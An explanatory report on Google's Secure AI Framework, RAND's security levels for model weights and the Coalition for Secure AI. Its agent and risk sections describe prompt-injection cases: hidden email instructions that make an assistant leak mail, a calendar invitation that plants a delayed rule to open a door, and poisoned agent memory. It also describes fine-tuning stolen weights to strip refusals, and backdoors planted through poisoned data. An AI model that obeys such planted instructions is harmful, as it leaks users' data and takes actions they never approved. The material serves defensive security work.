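# Google's Secure AI Framework and Google DeepMind's position on protecting model weights

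## Model weights, the people who might steal them, and RAND's five security levels

The Secure AI Framework (SAIF), which Google published in June 2023, is a guide to securing artificial intelligence systems. It treats theft of the model as one of several risks. Google DeepMind, the company's AI research laboratory, has a separate document for its most capable models, the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF). The FSF sets out, among other things, how strongly a developer should guard a model's weights, the learned numbers that hold its abilities. Other companies have similar policies. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compared twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and eleven include measures to stop unauthorised people from obtaining the weights. The usefulness of such a commitment depends on which attackers the measures would stop, and the FSF describes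 this in terms taken from a 2024 report by RAND, an American non-profit research organisation.

### What weights are, and why a theft is permanent

A large language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts them a little at a time until the model does its task well. The weights of the largest models take up terabytes. RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) focuses on them because they are the product of everything expensive that goes into a model: computing power, training data and research.

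Most of the money goes into training. RAND (2024) cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. By the report's figures, running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief who has the weights avoids the training cost and needs only the model's architecture (the arrangement of layers the weights fit into) and hardware to run it on. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

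Exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of weights out of the developer's systems. The trade publication SecurityWeek pointed out that a skilled intruder can copy the weights without altering the original file, so the developer may never find out. Finding out would not help much. A developer can close a customer's account or withdraw a model from its own servers, but it cannot disable a copy on somebody else's machine, and whoever holds that copy can make more. By 2024 RAND had counted one certain and one arguable case of a leading model leaking irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta's language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

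Someone who steals the weights can also get around the developer's safeguards. Prompt and answer filters, account checks and logs that staff can review all run on the developer's servers, so they are not copied with the weights. The developer also trains the model to refuse certain requests, but anyone who has the weights can train it further until it stops refusing. RAND judged abuse of stolen weights "without restrictions or monitoring" to be "eminently feasible". Running a model of several terabytes still requires substantial hardware, so stolen weights are more useful to a well-funded group than to a lone hobbyist.

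### Exfiltration, distillation and the theft of designs

People use the phrase "model theft" for exfiltration and also for two other things that call for different defences.

Distillation means training another model on a model's outputs to copy its abilities. The copier sends many questions through the public interface, collects the answers and trains their own model to imitate them. The result is an approximation, and the copier has to pay for the training. Securing the weights does nothing to prevent this, because the copier doesn't need access to them. The useful defences are limiting queries and watching for suspicious accounts. RAND's scope includes "mimicry" of weights, so its list of attacks includes distillation, along with a rarer technique called model extraction, in which the attacker works out the weights from the model's answers. The experts whom Nevo and colleagues consulted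 rated distillation as hard in 2024, with at best a middling chance of success even for the strongest states. They also marked it as an attack whose nature could change very rapidly, so the rating is a poor guide today.

Theft of designs or code gives the thief knowledge of how to build models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a companion RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), treats this as a separate problem. Unlike weights, which can stay on a few guarded servers, techniques are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. Some of the best can also be explained briefly. Participants in RAND's workshop thought that the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

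Weights and techniques also differ in their value to a thief. Stolen weights give the thief one working model immediately, while a stolen technique can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, provided the thief has the computing power, data and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that a company might reasonably protect its weights to a higher level than its techniques. A company that claims a security level should therefore name the asset it applies to.

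### Application security and weight security

Application security protects the software built around a model, including its inputs, outputs, data, plugins and users. One threat is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model will read. For example, an attacker might email someone whose AI assistant reads their messages, and the hidden instructions could make the assistant send private mail to a stranger. Stronger protection for the weights would not prevent this, because the weights never leave the data centre.

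Weight security deals with threats such as an attacker who tricks an engineer into revealing a password, finds an unmonitored backup of the weights and copies it abroad. This could happen even if every filter on the product works perfectly.

The two fields overlap in cases such as MathGPT, an application that used an OpenAI model to turn users' questions into Python code and then ran the code. An attacker wrote prompts that made the model produce code exposing the application's internal settings. RAND counts such prompt-triggered code execution as a route to weights, because running code on a developer's machines can be one step in a longer break-in. It does not count training data poisoning or any other kind of prompt injection.

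Google's SAIF has a much wider scope. In the announcement, Google listed stealing the model, poisoning the training data, prompt injection and extracting confidential information from training data. Only the first concerns the secrecy of weights. Google's summary of the framework's six elements also draws on application security, citing SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a web form, as a precedent for attacks on AI systems.

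### RAND's five classes of attacker

RAND announced the weights report in its 30 May 2024 newsletter. AI companies had begun to promise security in proportion to their models' capabilities without saying concretely what that meant, and the report was meant to give them and governments a common language. It drew mainly on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 from frontier AI companies and six government national security staff. The acknowledgements thank Phil Venables, one of the two Google executives who had signed the SAIF announcement a year earlier.

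Nevo and colleagues sort attacks into five operational capacity classes, OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind them. Each class includes all the abilities of the classes below it. Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to these classes.

| Class | Size of the operation | Typical attackers | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
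| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professionals; hacker groups on low-priority jobs | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer means but real access | Crime syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | State-sponsored groups, foreign intelligence agencies | SL4 |
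| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | The most capable states, on their few top priorities | SL5 |

State operations start at OC4, so SL4 is the lowest level meant to stop them. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. OC5 covers the handful that such a state cares about most, with a budget a hundred times larger. The classes describe operations, though, rather than who runs them, so a state's low-budget, half-hearted attempt may get no further than an ordinary criminal's, and SL3 could stop it.

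RAND places insiders, such as employees with authorised access, in OC3 alongside criminal syndicates because a robust defence against either costs about the same, though the measures only partly overlap. A system at SL2 is therefore not expected to withstand theft by a company's own staff, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks at that level.

### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

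The report identifies 38 attack vectors in nine categories. Experts scored each vector from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 percent, each further point raises that range by 20 percentage points, and 5 means more than 80 percent. The scores assume that the target is an average technology company with roughly SL1 security. Success means a real step towards obtaining the weights, which may still fall short of stealing them. The table lists the categories, with one vector from each and the scores Nevo and colleagues report for it.

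| Category | Vectors | One example | Scores, OC1 to OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Attacking software that lacks an available patch | 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Social engineering (tricking staff) | 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Planting a backdoor in an algorithm or product | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the data | 2, 2, 3, 5, 5 |
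| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Prompt-triggered code execution | 2, 3, 4, 4, 4 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1, 1, 2, 4, 5 |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Armed break-in | 1, 1, 1, 2, 4 |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Compromising services or equipment the company uses | 1, 2, 4, 5, 5 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Placing an agent in a job at the company | 1, 1, 1, 3, 5 |

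Almost anyone could carry out some of these attacks. Others are realistic only for states, such as planting job candidates, staging armed break-ins and reading secrets from the signals that hardware gives off. A company that plans only for criminals has no particular reason to prepare for these. The report is inconsistent about how many attacks only states could realistically carry out. Its main text gives eight, its summary gives "about a dozen", and its score table shows nine.

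The scores are rough averages of expert opinion. The experts agreed fairly well about OC1 to OC3 and much less about state attackers. Several with a national security background said that most of the top-end state attacks they knew of had never become public. Estimates based on public cases will therefore be too low. RAND cites one public case that involved Google, Operation Aurora, a phishing campaign that compromised trade secrets at Google and other leading American companies.

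### A level's goal and its benchmark

Each security level has a goal and a benchmark, which are easy to confuse. The goal is an outcome, such as SL3's goal of a system that "can likely thwart" crime syndicates or insiders. The benchmark is a list of the measures that the experts estimate a system needs, at a minimum, to meet the goal. RAND generally put each measure in the lowest level whose attackers could realistically succeed with the attack it blocks. Each level also includes the measures from the levels below it, and the lists quickly become demanding.

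- **SL1** asks for ordinary good practice, such as multifactor authentication and basic staff training.
- **SL2** keeps weights on servers only, never on laptops, and adds encryption, logging of sensitive interactions and outside security reviews.
- **SL3** lets authorised staff work with the weights only through software that makes copying hard, and requires an insider threat programme and two independent layers of security.
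- **SL4** stops trusting software alone. Hardware has to cap how fast data can leave the weight storage, and there are four independent layers. The benchmark also includes confidential computing, which shields data even while a processor is using it; in 2024 the technique was not ready for production.
- **SL5** puts weight storage on a completely isolated network, with eight independent layers and protection equal to what the US government requires for its most secret intelligence.

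A company can carry out every measure on the list and still miss the goal, for example by leaving a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly guarded server. It can also reach the goal through measures that are not on the list, and RAND says the benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Saying that a company "meets SL3" is therefore ambiguous. It may mean that the company has carried out the listed measures, which an auditor could check, or it may be a prediction that the system would withstand an attack by a crime syndicate.

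The prediction is weakest for states. The experts largely agreed about the SL1 and SL2 lists, but their views on SL4 and SL5 ranged from thinking the SL3 measures would hold off everyone to thinking no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted the number in the low tens, and others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND words its claims more carefully at the top level, saying that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations. In mid-2024 it considered SL5 out of reach for anyone. Some of the necessary measures might take five years to develop and put in place, and companies would probably need help from the national security community.

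The scale has lasted. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the attacker classes and security levels in July 2026 with their definitions intact.

### The Google documents, by date

- **June 2023:** the Secure AI Framework, which SiliconANGLE's *Google releases Secure AI Framework to help companies protect AI models* (2023) reported on 8 June; Google later added a Risk Map and a Risk Assessment.
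- **May 2024:** version 1.0 of DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, built around Critical Capability Levels, the thresholds at which a model without mitigations could pose a heightened risk of severe harm.
- **July 2024:** the launch of the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry body for shared security guidance under the standards organisation OASIS.
- **February 2025:** version 2.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework.
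- **September 2025:** version 3.0, the one that METR listed as current that December.
- **April 2026:** version 3.1, with a "Security Level 2+" that adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's SL2.

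## What the Secure AI Framework asks an organisation to do

### The announcement and its readers

Royal Hansen and Phil Venables, two Google security executives, announced the Secure AI Framework on 8 June 2023, almost a year before RAND published its security levels. They called it a "conceptual framework". It consists of principles and advice, with no tests or certificate. Google wanted AI models to be "secure-by-default" when organisations deployed them, meaning that the protections would already be on.

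Google's *Why SAIF?*, a page on the framework's website, offers SAIF to any organisation involved in creating AI models, products or features. Executives can use it to learn what kinds of risk AI brings, and engineers can look up how to secure a particular system. The page also describes SAIF as a public version of Google's internal framework, drawing on its product teams and on research at Google DeepMind. Most organisations in this audience will never train a large model but will build a product on one that another company trained, so they will worry mainly about what the model reads, what it answers and what it can do.

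In the announcement, Hansen and Venables list stealing the model first among their four examples of AI-specific risks, but none of the framework's six elements is about theft. The examples under those elements mostly concern inputs, outputs and monitoring.

Google also promised five kinds of follow-up work. It would recruit partners and help develop outside standards, including the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards institute. It would run workshops with customers and governments, share what its threat intelligence teams learned about attacks on AI systems, and release security products and open source tools. It would also extend its bug bounties, which pay outside researchers who report flaws, to cover AI. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, put total payments for AI-related issues at more than $430,000.

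### The six elements

An eleven-page implementation guide, Google's *Secure AI Framework Approach*, lists measures under each of the six elements. Organisations can apply the elements in any order.

*Expand strong security foundations to the AI ecosystem* extends ordinary information security, such as access control, encryption and checks on where software comes from, to AI systems. An organisation reviews its existing protections, works out which suit its AI systems, and fills the gaps. In the guide, Google advises it to measure afterwards whether the additions lowered the risk. The organisation should also keep track of its code, training data and other supply chain assets, and watch for unauthorised access to them. It should know who created each dataset and where it came from, and keep the data secure until it is destroyed. Google also advises keeping existing security staff and retraining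 them in AI, because a new hire with AI knowledge takes longer to learn how the institution works.

The guide's only explicit mention of a stolen model also comes under this element. Google says companies already encrypt data to limit who can read it, and that encryption "may also need to be used" to protect models and their data from theft or tampering. This is sound advice for files in storage, but it doesn't cover a model in use, when the processor normally needs the weights unencrypted. RAND's SL4 benchmark covers that case through confidential computing.

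*Extend detection and response to bring AI into an organization's threat universe* builds on security monitoring and incident response. The organisation monitors the inputs and outputs of its generative AI systems for anomalies and uses threat intelligence to anticipate attacks. The guide's measures include working out which threats matter for the type of AI in use and preparing an incident plan that covers harmful or biased output as well as break-ins. The organisation's abuse policy should also cover new kinds of incident, such as someone using the system to create malicious content. Monitoring inputs and outputs would do little against a thief who copies the weight file directly, because the thief never sends the model a prompt, so logs of who opened the file would be more useful.

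The element *automate defenses to keep pace with existing and new threats* calls for using AI to extend the automation that security teams have long used for repetitive work. In Google's example, an AI system helps an analyst understand a malicious program by quickly reviewing and summarising its code, then writes a YARA rule, a pattern that security tools use to find similar files. Google wants people to keep making the important decisions, such as what counts as a threat and how to respond, because AI systems can be biased or make mistakes. Most of this element is about using AI for security. To secure AI itself, it recommends listing the available tools for protecting models and training data.

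Large companies often try to reduce the number of overlapping security rules they follow. *Harmonize platform level controls to ensure consistent security across the organization* applies the same idea to AI. If every team secures its AI tools differently, the company pays several times for the same protection and probably still has gaps. The guide recommends periodically reviewing which models and applications staff are using, what data those run on and which safeguards they have, then standardising on as few tools and frameworks as possible. Google cites its own practice of building protections into Vertex AI, its platform for developing and running models, so that each application on the platform gets them.

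The element *adapt controls to adjust mitigations and create faster feedback loops for AI deployment* builds on red teaming, an older practice in which a company's own ethical hackers attack its systems to find weaknesses. The guide recommends running such exercises against AI products, keeping up with new attacks such as prompt injection and evasion, and using machine learning to improve detection. If the red team finds a way to misuse a model, the company should use the finding to strengthen its defences generally, not only to repair that flaw. It can also add newly discovered attacks to the training data.

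*Contextualize AI system risks in surrounding business processes* means applying ordinary risk assessment to AI. The organisation sets up a process for managing model risk, with a team that understands AI, security and risk management, and lists every model it uses and the risk of each use. It also decides which duties belong to a model's developer, the company that deploys it and its users. The level of protection should match the stakes. Google's examples are healthcare and finance, where a system can seriously affect people's lives, and marketing and customer service, which will probably need less security.

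Most of this is familiar security work. Techzine's *Google’s Secure AI Framework democratizes responsible AI use*, a trade press article on the launch, concluded that much of it also applies to conventional software. In Axios' *Google lays out its vision for securing AI* (2023), Google's Venables said that even people looking for more advanced approaches should remember that "you've got to have the basics right as well". The basics give some protection against theft, but RAND expects its SL1, which also consists of basics, to stop only amateurs.

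### A customer-service model in four steps

The guide sets out four steps for putting SAIF into practice, and Google still lists them on its current page about the framework. Chuvakin and Stone's Google Cloud paper, *SAIF in the real world*, describes a fictional, fast-growing online retailer that wants an AI agent called SupportBot 3000 to handle its support requests. The agent can cancel orders, make replacement purchases and call other software to test how products perform.

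The first step is to understand how the AI system will be used. The shop writes down which problem the system will solve and what data it needs. Google suggests considering how much the system's output could affect people, whether outsiders can reach the system, and whether the company is building its own model or using someone else's. SupportBot takes messages from anyone on the internet and needs access to orders and addresses. Suppose the shop pays a cloud provider for access to an existing model.

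**Step 2 is to assemble the team.** Google lists nine groups: the owners of the business case, security, cloud engineering, risk and audit, privacy, legal, data science, development, and responsible AI and ethics. In a small organisation, one person would cover several of these roles. Google wants them all involved from the start, so that the privacy specialist, for example, has a say before the engineers connect the bot to the customer database.

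**Step 3: level set with an AI primer.** Everyone on the team learns the basic terms and how developers build and test models. This can help the lawyer follow when an engineer explains that a customer's message could contain instructions the bot will obey.

**Step 4: apply the six elements.** For the shop, this might look as follows:

- It gives the bot access to the order system and nothing else. If it rents the model from a cloud provider, Chuvakin and Stone point out, the provider may already have suitable access roles that it can adapt.
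- It monitors conversations for anomalies and plans what to do if the bot starts cancelling the wrong orders.
- It uses automated tools to sort the alerts, and a person decides on the serious ones.
- It runs the bot on the same security tools as its other software.
- Its testers try to talk the bot into sending free replacements, and the developers use what the testers find to improve the defences.
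- It decides which actions the bot can take alone, such as cancelling a cheap order, and which need a person's approval.

Google's advice is inconsistent about how risky such a bot is. The 2023 guide gives customer service as an example of a use that needs less security. Chuvakin and Stone consider prompt injection more dangerous for SupportBot than for an internal assistant for new employees or a public chatbot, because SupportBot's actions have consequences in the real world. Their reasoning is the better guide, because a customer service bot is low-risk if it answers questions about opening hours but not if it spends the company's money.

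Model theft is hardly an issue for the shop in this example, because it uses the model through the provider's interface and never holds the weights. Protecting them is the provider's job. If the shop ran a model on its own servers, it would have a copy to protect, although a copy of an openly published model isn't secret unless the shop has trained it further on private data.

### The Risk Map's twelve components

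Google later added the SAIF Risk Map, a diagram of how organisations develop and use AI, with the risks and defences marked at each stage. According to *SAIF Map*, the bottom half shows how a model is developed and is mainly for "model creators", who train or fine-tune models. The top half shows how a model becomes part of a product and is mainly for "model consumers", who build applications on models. The online shop is a model consumer. A company like Google, which trains models and also builds products on them, is both.

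Google's *SAIF risk map components* divides the diagram into four areas with twelve components:

- **Data:** the original sources, the filtering and processing of what comes from them, and the finished training data.
- **Infrastructure:** the code and software frameworks, the process of training, tuning and evaluation, the storage of data and models, and the serving systems that make a model available to applications.
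- **Model:** the model itself, which Google defines as a pairing of code and weights, together with input handling and output handling, which filter what goes in and what comes out.
- **Application:** the product people use, and any agents or plugins it calls on to complete a task.

The map covers both tampering with model weights and stealing them. Google compares tampering with weights to tampering with the code of ordinary software, because changing either one changes how the system behaves. In its description of the infrastructure, Google also warns that attackers may steal models or weights from storage.

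Storage covers more than the finished model. During training, the system regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that moment, and keeps it until a newer one overwrites it. After training, the developer uploads the model to a central repository. A company that guards only the repository would leave the checkpoints exposed. Google's first recommendation is traditional security wherever models are trained, stored and served, including network protection and authentication for anyone seeking access.

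Google's *SAIF Risk Map*, an online tour of the diagram, shows where each risk enters, where someone could notice or encounter it, and where an organisation can reduce it. Prompt injection, for instance, enters with the model, because a model can confuse instructions with the data it is reading. It becomes visible when someone uses the model. Developers can reduce it by training and testing the model and by filtering inputs and outputs.

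### Fifteen risks and who is responsible for them

Google's *Risks* lists fifteen risks and the party that can mitigate each one. The last column of the table sorts the risks by what they endanger, which Google does not do. In that column, "application" covers a product's inputs, outputs, user data, plugins and users.

| Risk | What happens | Who can mitigate it | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
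| Data poisoning | Someone alters training data to degrade the model or plant a hidden backdoor | Creator | Training data |
| Unauthorised training data | A developer trains on data it has no permission to use | Creator | Training data |
| Model source tampering | An insider or supply chain attacker alters the code, its dependencies or the weights | Creator | Weights and code |
| Excessive data handling | A company collects, keeps or shares more user data than policy allows | Creator | Application |
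| Model exfiltration | Someone takes the model without authorisation | Both | Weights |
| Model deployment tampering | Someone alters the software that deploys or serves the model | Both | Serving software |
| Denial of ML service | Too many queries, or very costly ones, make the model unavailable | Consumer | Application |
| Model reverse engineering | Someone recreates the model by studying its answers | Consumer | Application |
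| Insecure integrated component | A flawed plugin or library lets an attacker in | Consumer | Application |
| Prompt injection | The model follows instructions hidden in its input | Both | Application |
| Model evasion | A slight change to the input produces a wrong result, as when stickers on a stop sign confuse a self-driving car | Both | Application |
| Sensitive data disclosure | The model reveals private data when someone queries it | Both | Application |
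| Inferred sensitive data | The model works out private facts about a person that its training data did not contain | Both | Application |
| Insecure model output | Unchecked output, such as a link to malware, reaches users or other software | Consumer | Application |
| Rogue actions | An AI agent does something nobody intended | Consumer | Application |

On this count, ten of the fifteen risks concern the application and two concern the weights. Of those two, only model exfiltration is about keeping the weights secret, while model source tampering is about changing them. Two of the classifications are debatable, because poisoned data eventually affects the weights through training and reverse engineering can produce a substitute for them. Counting both as weight risks would still leave nine for the application.

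Google makes model creators alone responsible for four risks, model consumers alone for five, and both for six. Surprisingly, it makes consumers responsible for preventing model reverse engineering, which covers distillation. Its example is Alpaca 7B, which Stanford researchers made by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA 7B on 52,000 examples of following instructions. The developer who paid to train the original model has the most to lose from such copying, but Google probably chose consumers because the defence, limiting how many queries each user can make, belongs to the application. A developer that sells access to its own model has the responsibilities of both creator and consumer.

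### The entry on model exfiltration

Google defines model exfiltration as "Unauthorized appropriation of an AI model, for replicating functionality or to extract intellectual property". It compares the threat to stealing code and mentions consequences for intellectual property, security and privacy. The definition mainly describes a commercial loss. The entry does not discuss the risk that a thief could remove a model's safeguards and use it to cause harm, which is the main reason DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers weights.

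The entry describes three ways to lose a model:

- An attacker breaks into a cloud environment and copies the model. Google adds that the saved file is "fairly modest" in size, so the size is no major obstacle.
- An insider takes it, or an outsider does so after taking over an insider's privileged account. This can happen where staff develop, build or deploy the model, or where it is running for customers.
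- An attacker has physical access to a device, such as a phone, with a model stored on it.

The remark about size holds for a small model, which fits easily on a memory stick, but not for the largest ones. The SL4 cap on how fast data can leave the storage would slow the copying of a very large model enough to give defenders time to notice.

Google cites one real case, the March 2023 leak of Meta's Llama, which RAND also counted. The leak got around Meta's licence review, but it fits the entry's own scenarios poorly. Meta was already giving the weights to outsiders who passed the review, so nobody needed to break into a cloud environment or take over an employee's account. The case therefore provides little evidence about how well the recommended controls work against an intruder.

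Three of the framework's 24 controls apply specifically to exfiltration, and Google's *Controls* describes each of the three in about a sentence. The 24 controls fall into six groups: data, infrastructure, model, application, assurance and governance.

| Control | What the organisation does | How it helps against theft |
|---|---|---|
| Model and data inventory management | Keeps track of all data, code, models and transformation tools | Makes a forgotten copy of the weights less likely |
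| Model and data access controls | Minimises internal access to models, weights and datasets, in storage and in use | Leaves fewer people who could copy the weights and fewer accounts worth hijacking |
| Secure-by-default ML tooling | Uses software and hardware that protect the confidentiality and integrity of AI assets | Removes some of the technical flaws an intruder could use |

Model creators are responsible for these three, as are consumers who store models themselves. The eight controls for assurance and governance also apply, because Google maps nearly all of them to every risk. They include red teaming, incident response and threat detection, which covers attacks from inside and outside the organisation.

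These measures are sensible, and RAND's lists include several like them, but RAND is much more specific. For example, it bans keeping weights on laptops. Google tells organisations to minimise access without suggesting how many people should have it or what those people should be able to do. The exfiltration entry also does not distinguish a lone criminal from an intelligence agency, so a company that implemented all three controls would still not know which attackers it could keep out.

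### The self-assessment

Heather Adkins, who leads security engineering at Google, and Venables launched a questionnaire based on SAIF on 24 October 2024, which they presented as a way for AI developers and organisations to take stock of their security (Adkins and Venables, 2024, *SAIF Risk Assessment*). It has thirteen questions and produces a report that lists which risks are relevant to the organisation and which it has already mitigated.

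Three questions in Google's *Risk Self Assessment* are relevant to model exfiltration. The organisation has to say whether it has a complete inventory of its models and datasets, whether it protects its development software and hardware against vulnerabilities, and whether it has "robust" access controls to minimise, detect and prevent unauthorised reading or copying. The access question is more precise than the corresponding control because it mentions copying and detection. Google does not define "robust", so firms with very weak and very strong controls could both answer yes.

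The self-assessment also lists a fourth control for exfiltration, model and data integrity management, which the other pages omit for this risk. This control is meant to make changes to a model detectable, which is useful against tampering. The shorter list is more sensible, because a thief can copy weights without changing them, so the control does little to prevent theft.

Google doesn't collect or share the answers, and it offers the tool for information only. A company can use it to start a conversation between its executives and engineers, which is roughly what Google suggests. A good result is not evidence that anyone has checked the company's security.

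### The extension to AI agents

Google announced SAIF 2.0 on 6 October 2025. Kotsovinos and Flynn, who lead security work at Google and Google DeepMind respectively, described it as a response to the risks of autonomous agents, which are AI systems that act on a user's behalf, for example by sending email or changing files. It consisted of a risk map for agents, new security features in Google's own agents, and the donation of SAIF's risk map data to the Coalition for Secure AI.

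The security features follow three principles. Agents must have clearly defined human controllers, their powers must be limited, and people must be able to observe their actions and planning. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025), a white paper from May 2025, had already named rogue actions and sensitive data disclosure as the key risks.

Google's *Focus on Agents* divides an agent into four components, each with its own weak point. Suppose someone asks an agent to read their email and book a trip.

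1. **Application and perception** take in the request, the email and other context. The agent has to tell the user's commands apart from text that merely happens to be in a message.
2. **The reasoning core**, one or more AI models, makes a plan and revises it as results come in. Malicious text in an email can change the plan at any of these points.
3. **Orchestration** connects the plan to the agent's memory, its tools and outside information. An attacker who gets a false instruction into the memory can affect later tasks too, and a third-party tool with a deceptive description can trick the agent into doing harm.
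4. **Response rendering** displays the result in a browser or an app. If the software doesn't clean the output first, the browser may run malicious code hidden in it.

The agent map covers the two risks from the May paper, both already on the list of fifteen. Agents make sensitive data disclosure more serious because they may have access to a person's email, files or entire computer. They can also leak this data in many ways, such as by sharing a document or putting the data into a web address. Rogue actions can be accidents, such as emailing private information to the wrong person, or attacks, some of which are designed to take effect later. In Google's example, an attacker hides a rule in a calendar invitation, and the agent opens the front door the next time the user says a certain unrelated word.

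There are three controls for agents, and all of them are the responsibility of model consumers:

- **Agent user control:** the user approves actions that change their data or that the agent takes on their behalf.
- **Agent permissions:** the agent gets only the tools and access it needs for the current task. An agent that fills in a form should share only the details the form requires.
- **Agent observability:** the system logs the agent's actions, tool use and reasoning so that people can audit them. Google marks this one as new.

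Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment*, a separate questionnaire, turns these controls into practical questions and adds others about safeguards in the model, limits within tools, screening of inputs and outputs, and testing against prompt injection. None of its seven questions concerns model theft.

Agents could still put weights at risk in a way that Google's agent pages do not discuss. Google warns that agents can disclose source code, internal documents and, in extreme cases, the credentials they hold. RAND counts compromised credentials among the main ways attackers could reach a developer's weights. If an AI company gives an agent access to the systems that store its models, an attacker who takes control of the agent may be able to do whatever its credentials allow, including copying the weights. Limiting the agent's permissions or keeping it away from weight storage altogether would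 reduce the danger.

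## The Coalition for Secure AI and what it has produced

### The launch and the scope

When Google announced SAIF, it promised to recruit partners and help develop outside standards. Thirteen months later, on 18 July 2024, Google and thirteen other companies launched the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) at the Aspen Security Forum. Adkins and Venables (2024) wrote in *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* that Google had spent the past year assembling the coalition because putting any industry framework into practice requires close collaboration and a forum for it. OASIS Open, which SiliconANGLE (2024) described as a non-profit that oversees several dozen open source software projects, hosts the coalition.

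OASIS Open (2024) listed Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA and PayPal as founding Premier Sponsors, and Amazon, Anthropic, Chainguard, Cisco, Cohere, GenLab, OpenAI and Wiz as additional founding sponsors. The founders included three leading developers of frontier models, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta joined as a Premier Sponsor in February 2026, according to CoSAI's *News & Blogs*.

Model theft is within the coalition's scope. OASIS Open listed it first among the risks that CoSAI would work on, and the coalition's charter (CoSAI, 2024) begins its list of examples with "stealing the model". The charter's list includes all four examples from the SAIF announcement and several attacks that infer private information from a model.

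CoSAI's charter excludes content safety. CoSAI uses this term for misinformation, bias and hateful content, but also for the use of models to write malware or phishing messages. It can therefore advise a company on protecting its model from theft, but much of what a thief might do with the model is outside its scope. This makes it awkward for CoSAI to develop a rule like DeepMind's, which calls for stronger protection as a model's dangerous abilities grow. The boundary is less clear in one workstream, which aims to prepare defenders for models that are good at hacking.

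### Who decides and who can contribute

Under CoSAI's *Mission and Scope*, the Project Governing Board controls strategy and budget and approves official publications. Each sponsor has one vote on the board, as does the Technical Steering Committee. The steering committee oversees the technical work and has seats for sponsors' representatives and for appointees from academia, non-profits and government. CoSAI's GitHub page lists David LaBianca of Google and Omar Santos of Cisco as co-chairs of the board, and J.R. Rao of IBM and Akila Srinivasan of Anthropic as co-chairs of the steering committee.

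The workstreams write the papers. Anyone can contribute for free after signing a licence agreement, whether or not their employer is a sponsor. CoSAI publishes its documents under a Creative Commons licence and its code under the Apache licence, so other organisations can reuse both.

The sponsors' votes could matter for a subject like weight security, because if a workstream drafted expensive requirements for frontier developers, some of those developers would vote on whether to publish them. There is no public sign that a sponsor has blocked anything. The charter also doesn't require sponsors to follow the coalition's advice. The signing paper described below is labeled "Non-Standards Track Work Product", meaning it is guidance and not an OASIS standard.

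Adkins and Venables counted 35 industry partners in CoSAI in October 2024. By its first anniversary in July 2025, the coalition claimed more than 45, as reported in Journal of Cyber Policy's *Coalition for Secure AI Marks First Anniversary with New Principles* (2025). OWASP, the AI Alliance and the Cloud Security Alliance, which do their own AI security work, have since joined the steering committee.

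### Four workstreams and their publications

CoSAI began with three workstreams and added a fourth, on AI agents, in June 2025. The table is based on CoSAI's earlier announcements and on the review of its second year, published in July 2026 (CoSAI, 2026).

| Workstream | Task | Main publications |
|---|---|---|
| Software supply chain security | Record where models and their components come from, and detect changes to them | Paper on supply chain risks and controls (June 2025); paper on model signing (September 2025) |
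| Preparing defenders | Help security teams respond to attacks that use AI and attacks on AI systems | Defender frameworks (July 2025); AI Incident Response Framework (October 2025) |
| AI security risk governance | Develop a list of risks and controls, a checklist and a scorecard | CoSAI Risk Map (September 2025); AI Shared Responsibility Framework (May 2026) |
| Secure design for agentic systems | Develop secure designs for AI agents | Design principles (July 2025); guide to Model Context Protocol security (January 2026); report on the future of agentic security (March 2026); paper on agents' identity and access (April 2026) |

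The supply chain workstream is the most closely connected to weights. It extends SLSA, a specification for recording how a piece of software was made, to AI models. The charter gives examples of what such a record should show, including who trained the model, whether they trained it securely and auditably, and whether anyone has tampered with it since. CoSAI planned to survey the field for each of the three original workstreams by the end of 2024. The board approved the supply chain paper, which CoSAI later called its "landscape paper", on 12 June 2025, more than five months late.

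The defenders' workstream plans to scale its advice as AI models become better at attacking computer systems. Its proposed work includes recommendations against abuse of public language models and guidance on building AI red teams. CoSAI is also preparing a paper on zero trust. A zero trust system checks every request for access, even when it comes from a person or machine already inside the company network. Of the papers CoSAI has announced, this one seems the most likely to help protect stored weights.

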